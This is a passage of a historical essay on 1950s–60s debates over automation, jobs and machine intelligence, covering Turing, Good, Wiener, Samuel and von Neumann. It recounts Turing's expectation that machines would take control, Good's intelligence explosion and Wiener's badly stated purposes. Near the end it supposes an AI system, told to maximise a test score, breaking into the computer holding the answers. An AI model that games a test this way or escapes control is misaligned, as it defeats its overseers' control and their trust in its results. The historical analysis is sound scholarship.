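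The figures show that automation and employment can rise together. In the telephone case, this seems to have happened because people made many more calls, even as each call took less of an operator's time. But Fairless's totals begin in about 1940, when roughly one American worker in seven was unemployed. Much of the growth since then came from war and the recovery from the Depression, so his evidence doesn't establish his claim that mechanisation was the chief cause.

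The subcommittee took a middle position. No witness had opposed automation, and the subcommittee expected only a small part of the labour force to feel the effects directly. It thought new industries such as electronics would create jobs, but warned against counting on them too heavily, because new industries tend to start out highly automated. It was most disturbed by the shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers that nearly all the witnesses expected, and it accepted evidence that the Soviet Union was graduating engineers at almost twice the American rate. The engineer Vannevar Bush was among those who gave this warning.

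### Retraining, wages and the shorter week

The subcommittee wanted employers to count the cost of retraining displaced workers against the savings from the machines. It also asked for better schools, help for places with persistent unemployment, and a stronger public employment service, particularly for middle-aged workers. Above all, it wanted a prosperous economy in which people who lost one job could find another. It proposed no major economic law, because it thought the Employment Act of 1946 already gave the government the right objectives.

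The unions wanted more, and their central argument was about purchasing power. If a factory doubles its output per worker and sells no more than before, it needs half as many workers, and the people it dismisses buy less from everyone else. The car workers' union therefore insisted that wages rise with productivity so that people could buy what they produced. Higher wages would address the question Berkeley's businessman had asked about customers without jobs, but they would also give employers more reason to buy machines.

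The union proposed a guaranteed annual wage, which would give workers 52 weeks of pay a year even if the company laid them off. Suppose a company replaces 117 workers with 41 and has no other work for the remaining 76. At $2 an hour for 40 hours a week, the company owes each of them up to $4,160 a year, or about $316,000 in total, less any state unemployment benefits. If it waits until sales are growing and moves the 76 to other jobs, the guarantee costs it nothing. The union expected the guarantee to influence when companies automated and where they put new plants.

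In June 1955 Ford agreed to a weaker version, which topped up state unemployment benefit for at most 26 weeks. Even the full guarantee would have protected only people who already had jobs. A company could still automate gradually by not replacing workers who retired, which would leave fewer jobs for young people. The labour force was growing by more than 750,000 people a year, and the subcommittee wrote that it would have to revise its view of automation greatly if the machines reduced young people's chances of work.

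A shorter week would have spread the work among more people. Ninety people working 40 hours provide 3,600 hours of labour, the same as 120 people working 30 hours. But if each still earns $80 a week, the payroll rises from $7,200 to $9,600, and the cost of each product stays the same only if output per hour rises by a third. Union witnesses expected hours to fall markedly. Most industrial witnesses thought people would prefer new products to more leisure. The subcommittee agreed that people would be able to choose between the two, and said that they should not treat a shorter week as a way to share out too little work.

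Reuther called for planning as a remedy and proposed a permanent committee of government, companies and unions to study the effects of automation. Friedrich Pollock, a German economist of the Frankfurt School who published a book on automation in 1956, doubted that the market alone would provide enough new jobs and wanted more extensive economic planning. He also feared a sharp division between the few people who ran automated industry and everyone else.

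### Why these remedies enclosed nothing

None of these measures requires anyone to decide which machines are dangerous. A retraining course is the same whether its students lost their jobs to a computer or to a foreign competitor. The subcommittee asked for programmes against local unemployment "whatever the cause or causes of distress may be", so a town that had lost a cotton mill would qualify alongside one that had lost jobs to automation. The remedies support people while they move from old work to new, without restricting the use of machines.

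This suited the kind of harm the writers had in mind. A boundary can help when the danger is that someone will misuse a thing or that it will escape. But an automatic engine line puts people out of work by making engines cheaply, which is the reason for building it, so a boundary around it would contain the benefit along with the harm.

American law treated atomic energy and automation differently. Since 1954 companies had been able to own nuclear reactors, but only with a federal licence. They needed no permission to install automatic production machinery, such as the 14-unit machine at the car manufacturer Nash, which performed 179 operations and reduced the labour of machining cylinder heads by more than 80%.

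The union's report quoted another unnamed expert who wanted a public body with power to speed up or delay the introduction of "robot machines" according to the public welfare. Berkeley had coined the term, and the proposed body was close to the commission he had proposed in 1949. It would have needed to define the machines it could delay, and the subcommittee's own definition was broad enough to include printed circuits. The union did not adopt the proposal and relied instead on the guaranteed wage, which made badly timed automation expensive without forbidding it.

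### Employment in the following decade

Civilian employment in the United States rose from about 62 million in 1955 to about 71 million in 1965, a larger increase than the roughly 7.5 million implied by the subcommittee's figures for labour force growth. Unemployment was 4.4% in 1955, came close to 7% in the recession years 1958 and 1961, and fell back to 4.5% in 1965. The industrial witnesses were right about working hours, since the average factory week was still slightly over 40 hours.

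These totals do not rule out every forecast of displacement. TIME's article about Wiener's dinner with managers had quoted a speaker named Gulick, who expected intelligent machines to replace some 7.5 million workers in ten years. That many people could have lost jobs and found others while total employment grew. National employment can also grow while a town loses its main employer. The subcommittee had heard that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana, and Studebaker stopped making cars there in December 1963. Studebaker had been losing to larger rivals for years, so automation was at most part of the cause.

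Congress responded to the high unemployment of the early 1960s by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included Reuther. The commission reported in February 1966 that technology eliminated particular jobs, but that the general level of unemployment depended on demand for goods and services. It estimated that output per hour in the private economy had grown about 3.2% a year since 1947, up from roughly 2% before the end of the war. At 3.2% a year, output per hour rises by 37% in a decade, far less than the 400% required by the forecast that one man would do the work of five.

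The commission also proposed ways of managing change, but it went well beyond the 1955 recommendations. It wanted the government to provide useful public jobs for people who could not find other work, a minimum income for families, two more years of free education after high school, and a national computer system to match people with vacancies.

The commission's explanation fits the timing, because unemployment fell after a large tax cut in 1964 and rising military spending on Vietnam had increased demand. This supports the view that enough spending could offset the automation of that period, but it does not show that a peacetime market would always supply that spending. The evidence did not persuade the critics. Dissent's *Real News and Automated Villains* complained that Look, Fortune and the New York Times had published glowing accounts of automation within a few days of one another, while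 playing down more worrying government and private reports.

The decade was also a test of automation with little atomic energy. Berkner predicted in 1955 that nuclear energy would be flowing into industry within ten years, but in 1965 nuclear plants supplied less than 1% of American electricity.

### Computers without the atomic comparison

In February 1965 Simon Ramo, president of the Bunker-Ramo Corporation, joined a panel at the California Institute of Technology on the future effect of computers. In the 1950s his previous company had directed the engineering of America's intercontinental missiles. He knew a great deal about both computers and nuclear weapons, but his forecast, printed in Caltech's *Computers and Humanity* (1965), did not mention atomic energy.

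Ramo asked his audience to imagine national networks that stored and constantly updated the information used in medicine, law, business and government. A doctor could enter a patient's details and immediately receive part of what he might have learned by consulting thousands of colleagues. Ramo thought such networks could affect medicine as much as surgery had. Citizens might use devices at home to answer questions on public issues, though he added that the same system could mislead them.

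Ramo was not worried about leisure or unemployment. He had tried to estimate the labour needed to modernise American transport, banking, manufacturing and education, and said the work would take decades and cost trillions of dollars. His estimate shows that there was plenty worth doing, but not that anyone would pay for it. Ramo acknowledged this when he said the investment would be sound if people could bring themselves to make it.

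Louis Rader of General Electric, another member of the panel, compared the manufacturing industries that used the least labour with those that used the most. The four that used the least, including chemicals and petroleum, needed 77 man-hours for each $1,000 of output, and their employment had grown by 51% in 15 years. The four that used the most, including textiles and clothing, needed 270 man-hours, and their employment had fallen by 7%. Rader concluded that investment in machinery protected jobs because it let an industry compete with imports. He may be right, but companies also invest where sales are already growing, so demand for chemicals could have driven both the investment and the hiring.

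Daniel Halacy's *Computers* (1962), written for general readers, opened with machines that processed cheques, controlled bakeries and handled airline tickets. It put the American market for computers that year at just under $3 billion and the industry's workforce at more than 150,000. Halacy repeated the phrase "second industrial revolution" and explained that the computer was beginning to do for brains what the steam engine had done for muscles. His choice of the steam engine is another sign that the comparison with atomic energy was optional.

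Halacy did not compare computers with atomic energy in his opening pages. He mentioned nuclear weapons only when noting that small computers guided the Polaris, Atlas and Minuteman missiles. He quickly moved on to more pleasant uses, including a worldwide computer "programmed" for peace, which would take in all recorded history and economic data and print out the best plan for everyone. Dubarle had feared a machine of this kind in 1948 because of the power it would give a state, but Halacy thought it would have no selfish interests unless someone fed them in.

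## Whether a machine can do more than its instructions

Computer builders had been claiming since the 1940s that a machine does only what people tell it to do. Halacy's assurance that a computer would have no selfish interests unless someone fed them in was a version of this claim. If the claim is true, all the danger comes from the users, and the comparison with atomic energy is much weaker, because plutonium above the critical size reacts whatever its owner wants.

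The claim that a machine can do only what it is instructed to do is older than the electronic computer. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She said it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on the language of computing, finds a similar view in the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1887 that every reasoning machine was "destitute of all originality, of all initiative".

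### The case for the obedient machine

Douglas Hartree, who had used ENIAC, told BBC listeners in May 1951 that a machine could not do more than its instructions. He knew the best objection to this view, which was that newer computers stored their instructions in the same place and form as their numbers, so a program could alter its own instructions while it ran. Jones, who worked from the BBC's transcripts, quotes Hartree's warning that this did not mean the machine was thinking for itself. The programmer still had to work out every alteration in advance, along with the test for when to make it, and the machine carried out these orders "literally and blindly and without thinking".

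A programmer who wants the sum of 100 numbers, stored in places 1 to 100, could write 100 separate instructions. Or she could write three. The first is "add the number in place 1", the second raises the place number in the first by one, and the third sends the machine back to the start until all 100 numbers have been added. On the 57th round the machine obeys "add the number in place 57", an instruction nobody wrote. But nobody would call it original, because it follows completely from the three she wrote.

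Max Newman, the Manchester mathematician who spoke next in the series, thought the essential property of these machines was that they could do a big job from a few instructions. If a job of 100,000 steps needed a tape of 100,000 instructions, he said, whoever punched the tape might as well do the sums themselves. He saw more readily than Hartree why people compared computers with minds, and he attributed the comparison to the complicated behaviour that a short program could produce.

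Howard Aiken put it more bluntly in 1950, telling The Saturday Evening Post that computers "can't think any more than a stone" and that there would never be a substitute for the mathematician. The magazine's account of a job on his Mark II at Harvard supports his view. The Air Force wanted to know how fast a new bomber should fly under any conditions to get the most miles per gallon of fuel. Peter Young, one of Aiken's mathematicians, spent two days arranging 100 items of data and putting them on punched tape. The machine then produced 7,920 results in 36 hours. Young would have needed a month of round-the-clock work to do the same calculations with pencil and paper. But Mark II carried out only the calculations he had chosen, and it would have printed nonsense if he had put nonsense on the tape.

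Aiken also said that the ultimate goal of calculating machines was to design other machines. He evidently saw no contradiction, presumably because he thought of design as another calculation for a mathematician to lay out beforehand. Later writers drew a very different conclusion from the same idea.

Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, set the highest standard in a June 1949 address to the Royal College of Surgeons, published in the British Medical Journal. In *The mind of mechanical man*, Jefferson (1949) refused to agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. He said no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, "grief when its valves fuse", or anger when it did not get what it wanted.

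Jefferson was discussing whether machines were the equals of brains, not whether they were safe. His argument still bears on the danger, because a machine that cannot be angry has no reason to rebel as Čapek's robots did. Together with Hartree's point about programs and Aiken's about who does the thinking, it makes a strong case that governments should have looked for trouble among the people giving the orders. That case was correct about every computer working in 1950.

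Hartree was the most careful of them about the future. In a 1949 book, he quoted Lovelace and added that her remark did not rule out electronic equipment that could "think for itself" or learn, a possibility he called "a stimulating and exciting question". Aiken was willing to say "never", but Hartree applied the claim only to the machines of the time.

### Turing on surprise and learning

Alan Turing, the mathematician who had designed the ACE, was by then working on the Manchester computer. Turing (1950) answered Jefferson and Lovelace in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

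Turing replied to Jefferson that if feeling were the only proof of thought, nobody could be sure that other people think. People avoid this problem with "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that kept giving such answers as an easy contrivance.

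This reply does not show that a machine could feel anything, but that does not matter for the question of danger. Harm depends on what a machine does, and a machine could do the same things with or without feelings.

Turing's first answer to Lovelace was that machines often surprised him. He thought people denied this because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer an untried number. Testing every possible number at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years.

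This is a weak answer to Hartree. Turing wrote that program, and anyone with the instructions could predict its replies by following them with a pencil, so an observer's surprise is evidence about the observer rather than the machine. Turing himself did not expect the point to silence his critics.

Turing's argument about learning is better. He estimated that a machine would need a program of about a billion binary digits to play the imitation game well. He wrote about 1,000 digits a day, so 60 people working at that rate would need about 50 years to write the program, if they threw nothing away. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educating it. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. Teachers could later give it orders in a symbolic language.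 Turing had already taught a few things to one such machine, though he did not consider the experiment a real success.

He anticipated the objection that a machine's rules can't change, since a complete set of rules would already determine how the machine responds to every experience. He accepted that the basic rules stay fixed and said learning changes only temporary, lesser rules. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because other laws can change while it stays in force.

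The teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought Lovelace's claim looked strange once people had given up that aim. Here he does answer Hartree. The programmer of the 100 additions knows what the 57th instruction will be. The programmer of a child machine knows how it changes its rules, but not what they will be after a year of lessons from someone else. The machine still obeys its original program, but its owner can no longer use that fact to predict much of what it will do.

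In this part of the article, Turing compared logical errors to falls from an unfenced cliff. He wrote that a reasoning machine without strict built-in safeguards would not necessarily make such errors, just as people do not necessarily fall over cliffs that have no fence. It could learn a rule that worked like "Do not go too near the edge". The passage is about errors in logic, not public danger. But a learned rule is a very different safeguard from Berkeley's fence, because an inspector can't see from outside whether it is there.

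### A mind like an atomic pile

Turing then illustrated Lovelace's objection with two comparisons. Under this objection, an idea put into a machine produces some response that then dies away, like the note of a piano string after the hammer strikes. Turing also compared the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early name for a reactor, that is below critical size. The neutron causes a disturbance that eventually stops. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would probably go on increasing "until the whole pile is destroyed".

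Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one of them prompts on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a smallish proportion were supercritical, and that an idea presented to one of these might grow into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

If each idea prompts an average of *k* new ideas, one idea leads to *k* ideas in the first round of replies, *k* × *k* in the second, and so on, for a total of *S*.

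*S* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

Multiplying every term by *k* gives the same series without its first term, so *kS* = *S* − 1. Therefore *S* = 1/(1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.8 the total is 5, and at *k* = 0.99 it is 100. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| Ideas prompted by each idea (*k*) | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
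| 0.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 64 | 100 |
| 1 | 11 | 101 | No limit |
| 1.01 | 11.6 | 173 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | About 152,000 | No limit |

An increase from 0.8 to 0.99 multiplies the eventual total by 20. At 0.99 the total eventually levels off, while at 1.01 it grows without limit, yet after ten rounds the totals are 10.5 and 11.6. Someone watching only the early rounds could easily mistake one for the other.

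Berkeley had compared what computers and atomic energy could do to people, whereas Turing compared how they might work. Turing's analogy includes critical size, which Berkeley's lacked, and this explains how a machine could be harmless at one size and beyond anyone's control at a slightly larger one. Turing did not give that warning himself. The supercritical cases in his analogy are creative people, and he proposed no controls.

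Turing did not claim that the analogy proved anything, and called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". The main difficulty is deciding what to count as an idea, since ideas, unlike neutrons, differ in worth, and a machine can easily produce any number of worthless ones. In a talk the following year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) pointed out that people already knew how to build a machine that would make every possible statement, and that its verdicts would be useless. For the analogy to work, *k* must count only ideas worth having, and nobody had a way to measure that in a machine or a person. Physics also fixes a pile's critical size, whereas Turing gave no reason to think that adding storage or speed would raise *k* in a mind.

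### Turing's machines in control

In his 1951 talk, Turing described a machine with a memory of everything it had said, heard and done, and indexes for looking up how similar choices had turned out. A schoolmaster who knew nothing about its inner workings would teach it, using two keys that stood for pleasure and pain. A tape of random digits would influence some of its choices, so its experience would not completely determine its behaviour.

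Turing expected intellectuals to oppose such machines because they feared for their jobs. He thought they would be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, he thought, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, whose people have destroyed their machines for fear of this.

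Turing gave reasons to expect the machines to become cleverer than people, but did not say why they would want to take control. His two keys suggest a possible answer, because a machine that learns to seek pleasure signals might come to care about who holds the key. He did not draw this connection himself.

Turing did not think the danger was close either. *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), broadcast ten days after Hartree's talk, defended the view that it was not altogether unreasonable to call digital computers brains. Turing told listeners that people might keep intelligent machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that the species would still feel greatly humbled. He thought that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. In January 1952 the BBC brought him together with Jefferson, Newman and the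 philosopher Richard Braithwaite for *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), the earliest known recorded discussion of artificial intelligence. Turing said it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to stand a chance in his game with no questions barred.

In his 1950 article, Turing briefly dismissed people who found the consequences of thinking machines so dreadful that they hoped such machines were impossible. He called this the "Heads in the Sand" objection and said that those who raised it needed consolation more than refutation.

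### Good's explosion

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, used the atomic comparison to make a forecast. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he recalled a cliché of early computing conferences, that a computer always follows its program unless it breaks down. He thought the saying had helped explain early computers to beginners but was becoming less useful.

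One of Good's examples was a geometry program that proved that if two sides of a triangle AOB, OA and OB, are equal, its base angles are equal too. Schoolchildren usually learn to prove this by drawing an extra line down the middle, but the machine's proof didn't need one. It treated the triangle and its mirror image, BOA, as two triangles. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle between them is the same, so the two triangles match and the base angles are equal. Good thought that some such proofs were better than those the programmers would have found. Pappus of Alexandria knew this one in the fourth century, but nobody had put it into the machine.

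Good's main argument starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which he thought would be the hardest to build. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then probably be possible, though it would cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". He explained in a footnote that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred in any science. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, and admitted that he might be wrong.

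I. J. Good gave the idea its lasting name, "intelligence explosion", in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that the explosion would follow because designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. The first ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

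Aiken had named the same goal of machines that design machines, and had seen nothing in it to fear. Good's conclusion that self-improvement would produce an explosion holds only if the gains stay large enough, as Turing's arithmetic shows. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second adds another 10%, and so on. After 50 designs, the latest machine is 117 times as good as the first. But if each improvement is harder to find and the gain is only half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), no machine ever gets more than about 21% better than the first. Good did consider whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and bet that it did not, but he offered little evidence for this.

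Good was also optimistic about control. He thought machines could make sensible political and economic suggestions, and would need to, because they would cause unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation. When others doubted that a machine without feelings could have motives, he replied that a homing missile behaves as if it has one. He wanted a single great machine under the United Nations because he feared that rival machines would come into conflict. The planners of 1946 had similarly wanted a single authority for dangerous atomic work, but for a different reason. If America and Russia each built a machine, he expected the two to meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. Within a page, Good had moved from machines that people control to machines that settle the Cold War by themselves, apparently without thinking the change needed defending.

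### Wiener and the literal-minded machine

Norbert Wiener's view had once been close to Hartree's. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes a 1952 paper in which Wiener wrote that machines did not threaten people with an independent will and were dangerous only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". By December 1959, when he lectured to a meeting of American scientists in Chicago, he had changed his emphasis considerably.

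In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture published in *Science* in May 1960, Wiener (1960) asked readers to reject entirely the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this might make them both effective and dangerous.

Wiener thought people could probably understand any machine in the end, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if his brakes work and he understands cars well. Wiener also pointed out that a switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles are sound but he can't stand up because he no longer receives signals from them about his position. Learning machines made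 the problem worse, because their designers no longer knew the steps by which the machines reached their conclusions.

Wiener then turned to stories in which someone gets exactly what he asked for. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and soon an official from his son's factory arrives to say that the son has died in the machinery and the company is offering £200 as a consolation. Wiener thought that the magic in these stories was dangerous because it carried out requests literally, and that a machine would be dangerous for the same reason. He warned that anyone who starts a machine he can't stop in time had better be sure he has given it the purpose he really wants, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

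His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed to maximize production. If it makes 100,000 bottles a day and the owner can sell only 60,000, after six months he has more than seven million unsold bottles. At five cents each, they have cost him about $365,000. The machine has followed the owner's instructions correctly, but he wanted a profit.

This is Wiener's most important contribution to the argument because it holds even if Hartree was completely right. A machine that carries out orders "literally and blindly" is the kind that fills the warehouse. On the obedient-machine view, the danger came from bad people. Wiener showed that an honest owner with a sensible aim could do harm by stating that aim carelessly, and that a more obedient machine would not help him.

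The bottle factory is a poor illustration of speed, however, because the owner could have looked into his warehouse at any time during the six months. Wiener's military example is better. He thought that countries might use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points, and nobody would have time to notice the mistake.

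Wiener added a general reason to expect trouble. Slave owners had wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and completely subservient, and he thought these qualities did not go together. He suspected that many clever Greek slaves had controlled their duller Roman masters. The comparison with machines is less helpful than it looks, because the Greeks had all the needs and desires of free men before they became slaves, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get such desires.

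In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener took his examples from theology as well as fairy tales. He asked whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature, as God does with the devil in the Book of Job, and answered that a programmer could already play one against his own program and lose. He had no patience with people who hoped that machines would let them stop thinking. *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report published shortly before his death in March 1964, asked him whether computers might some day get the upper hand. Wiener said there was definitely such a danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". That October, Burck (1964) wrote in *Will the computer outwit man?*, published in the business magazine Fortune, that the human race had always feared its own devices.

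### The draughts program

Wiener's evidence that machines had already surpassed their designers came mainly from a draughts (checkers) program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Wiener reported that such programs could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He thought that they therefore "most definitely escape" their maker's fully effective control, and that they show originality in both tactics and strategy.

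Samuel had described the program in IBM's research journal in 1959. There are too many lines of play to follow each one to the end of the game, so the program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached. It then chose the move that led to the best score it could secure against good replies. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the difference in pieces and the freedom to move.

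The program learned in two ways. The simpler was to store positions with their scores. If the program looked three moves ahead and reached a position whose stored score also came from looking three moves ahead, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. The other was to compare the score it gave a position without looking ahead with the score it got by looking ahead, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. It practised against a copy of itself with fixed weights, and when it won, the copy adopted the new weights. The program also chose 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and dropped those that proved unhelpful.

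An invented example with two features shows how this changes play. Suppose a piece is worth 10 points and each available move is worth 1. Position A leaves the program a piece ahead with three moves available, for 13 points. Position B leaves it level with eight moves, for 8 points, so it chooses A. After many games, it has raised the value of a move to 3. A now scores 19 and B scores 24, so it gives up the extra piece to get B. Nobody told it to make that sacrifice, but someone did tell it to count moves and write the rule by which it raised their value.

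Samuel reported that the program learned to play better than he did in 8 to 10 hours of machine play, even less than Wiener's figure. He had given it the rules, the list of features and the information that being ahead in pieces is good, but not the weights of the other features, or even whether each was good or bad.

Outplaying Samuel was a modest achievement, since he was an engineer and not a champion. The program's best-known success came in 1962, when it won a publicised game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player. University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the win historic but says that people exaggerated it over time, until many believed that draughts was a "solved" game and researchers largely ignored it for 25 years. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship. Wiener had noticed in 1960 that such programs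 were clumsy at finishing off an opponent, because they used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one. Their programmers had built in this limit, and the programs did not learn to overcome it.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel did not think he had built anything that escaped his control. He replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, using Wiener's own title with the words "A Refutation" added. He argued that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces nothing that people have not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or lesser ones that it derives from those by rules the programmer has specified. Samuel accepted that a program might one day change its own rules, or that one machine might design a better one, but only if someone first told it how to proceed. He thought a machine could carry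 out human wishes in ever more elaborate ways but could never have wishes of its own.

Samuel could say better than anyone what his program contained, and he has the stronger case on the question of will. Nothing in a weighted sum of 16 features suggests a desire to win, let alone to do anything else. Wiener had invited this reply by talking of originality and of the clever slave.

But most of Wiener's argument applies even to a machine without a will, such as the bottle factory. The danger requires only a badly stated purpose, a machine that pursues it in unforeseen ways, and too little time to step in. Samuel's own program met the second condition, since he could not have predicted what weights it would settle on. It was harmless because it did not meet the other two. Winning at draughts was exactly what he wanted, and he could switch the machine off between moves. A program's subsidiary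 aims do derive from its programmer's, but they can still cause harm if the programmer made a mistake in stating the original aim.

Samuel and Wiener could both point to the same program because they meant different things by "put into it". For Samuel, everything that followed from his rules was already in them. Turing had identified this assumption in 1950, when he said people wrongly think they know all the consequences of a fact as soon as they know the fact. A programmer can be fully responsible for a result he had no way of expecting, which supports both Samuel's view that the programmer is to blame and Wiener's view that there is something to worry about.

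Samuel kept to his position. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981, he described Wiener's later views as an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. His covering letter is a little less certain. Computers were by then taking over many tasks that people had thought belonged to man, and Samuel feared that Wiener's obsession would have greatly increased if Wiener had foreseen this.

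Recent AI systems learn far more of their behaviour than Samuel's program did, and some can operate other computers. Suppose someone tells such a system to get the highest score it can on a test, and it breaks into the computer that holds the answers. Wiener's idea of a badly stated purpose would explain the break-in without assuming that the machine has a will of its own. Samuel's assurance that the aim must have come from people would not prevent it.

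## Whether dangerous uses can be separated from useful ones

If Samuel was right that a machine's aims always come from people, a government could in principle make computers safe by keeping them away from the wrong people and the wrong jobs, but it would first have to tell dangerous uses from useful ones. John von Neumann, who had worked on both the hydrogen bomb and the electronic computer, thought no such division would last in any field of technology.

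*Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955) discussed atomic energy, automation and control of the climate together. Von Neumann published it in Fortune in June 1955, soon after joining the Atomic Energy Commission. It was part of "The Fabulous Future", a series for which Fortune asked several public figures, including the union leader George Meany, to imagine America in 1980. The Free Press describes the rest of the series as cheerful apart from a few quibbles.

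### A world with no room left

Von Neumann thought the trouble came from the earth's limited size. Since the eighteenth century, industry had supplied more energy, easier control and faster communication. But people still thought and reacted at the same speed, so they mostly used the new techniques to do larger things in the same time. With a telegraph instead of a horse, for example, an official could govern a continent, but he couldn't govern a county much faster. The world could absorb the resulting tensions while there was new territory to expand into, but by 1955 that territory was running out. Von Neumann predicted that war would soon make every nation as insecure as a country no bigger than Manhattan would have been when armies fought with the weapons of 1900.

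Von Neumann was hopeful about what the techniques could do. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, "just like the unmetered air", and that automation would advance quickly either way. Steam engines had regulated their own speed since James Watt's time, but electronic parts allowed much more elaborate control. Some machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes performed many millions of planned actions a second, with only a few errors a day or week. In a talk on defence in atomic war, he estimated that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945.

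Climate control seems to have worried John von Neumann most. He thought people could melt polar ice by spreading a thin layer of coloured matter over it, so that it reflected less sunlight, and that this would cost about as much as building a railway system or another major industry. The same knowledge would make climate warfare possible, and he wrote that the nuclear problems of 1955 might then seem simple.

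John von Neumann wrote that atomic energy, automation and climate control were all useful but could "lend themselves to destruction". He gave examples for atomic energy and the climate but none for automation, so he left that part of his claim unsupported. Missile guidance would have been an obvious example, since he had chaired the Air Force committee that recommended building an intercontinental missile.

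### Lions and lambs

The answer von Neumann most wanted to rule out was a ban on whichever technique looked worst. He thought useful and harmful techniques were so close together everywhere "that it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Fortune's introduction to his essay happened to supply an example. It credited a computer of his with a key role in building the hydrogen bomb, and also with new understanding of the weather. (Fortune called it MANIAC, a name people used for both his machine at Princeton and its relative at Los Alamos.)

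His evidence came from military secrecy, where people had managed to keep secret science apart from open science for perhaps five years at a time and had not expected to do better. The atomic and hydrogen bombs fit this estimate. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima. In November 1955, five months after the essay appeared, it tested a hydrogen bomb comparable to the one the United States had exploded three years earlier.

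Von Neumann argued that useful technology would have to be separated from harmful technology permanently, even though a few years' delay can be worth having in an arms race. He thought this would fail because, if every country gave up a weapon, the first to break the rule would gain the most. A ban would therefore need worldwide enforcement by a strong authority, which could exist only if countries had already settled the quarrels that made them want the weapon. The negotiations of 1946 had recently failed in much this way.

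He also thought prohibition went against the spirit of the industrial age. People might accept a ban after the disasters they feared had happened, but even the Second World War had not disillusioned them enough to accept it. Wiener had likewise written in 1948 that suppressing the new techniques was impossible.

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that memories of the last war would restrain people for long. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote. He expected safety to be only relative, and to depend on a long series of small, correct decisions that required "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

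This remedy offers very little guidance. He did not say who should make the decisions or how anyone would recognise a correct one. A country that builds a weapon because it expects its rival to do so may also think it is being patient and intelligent. He defended the lack of detail by arguing that it would be unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance, since most first guesses about the effects of a new technology turn out to be wrong.

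He also overstated the link between usefulness and danger. He wrote that the more useful the new techniques could be, the more they could upset the balance between countries. But penicillin was one of the most useful inventions of the 1940s, and it did not make any country less secure.

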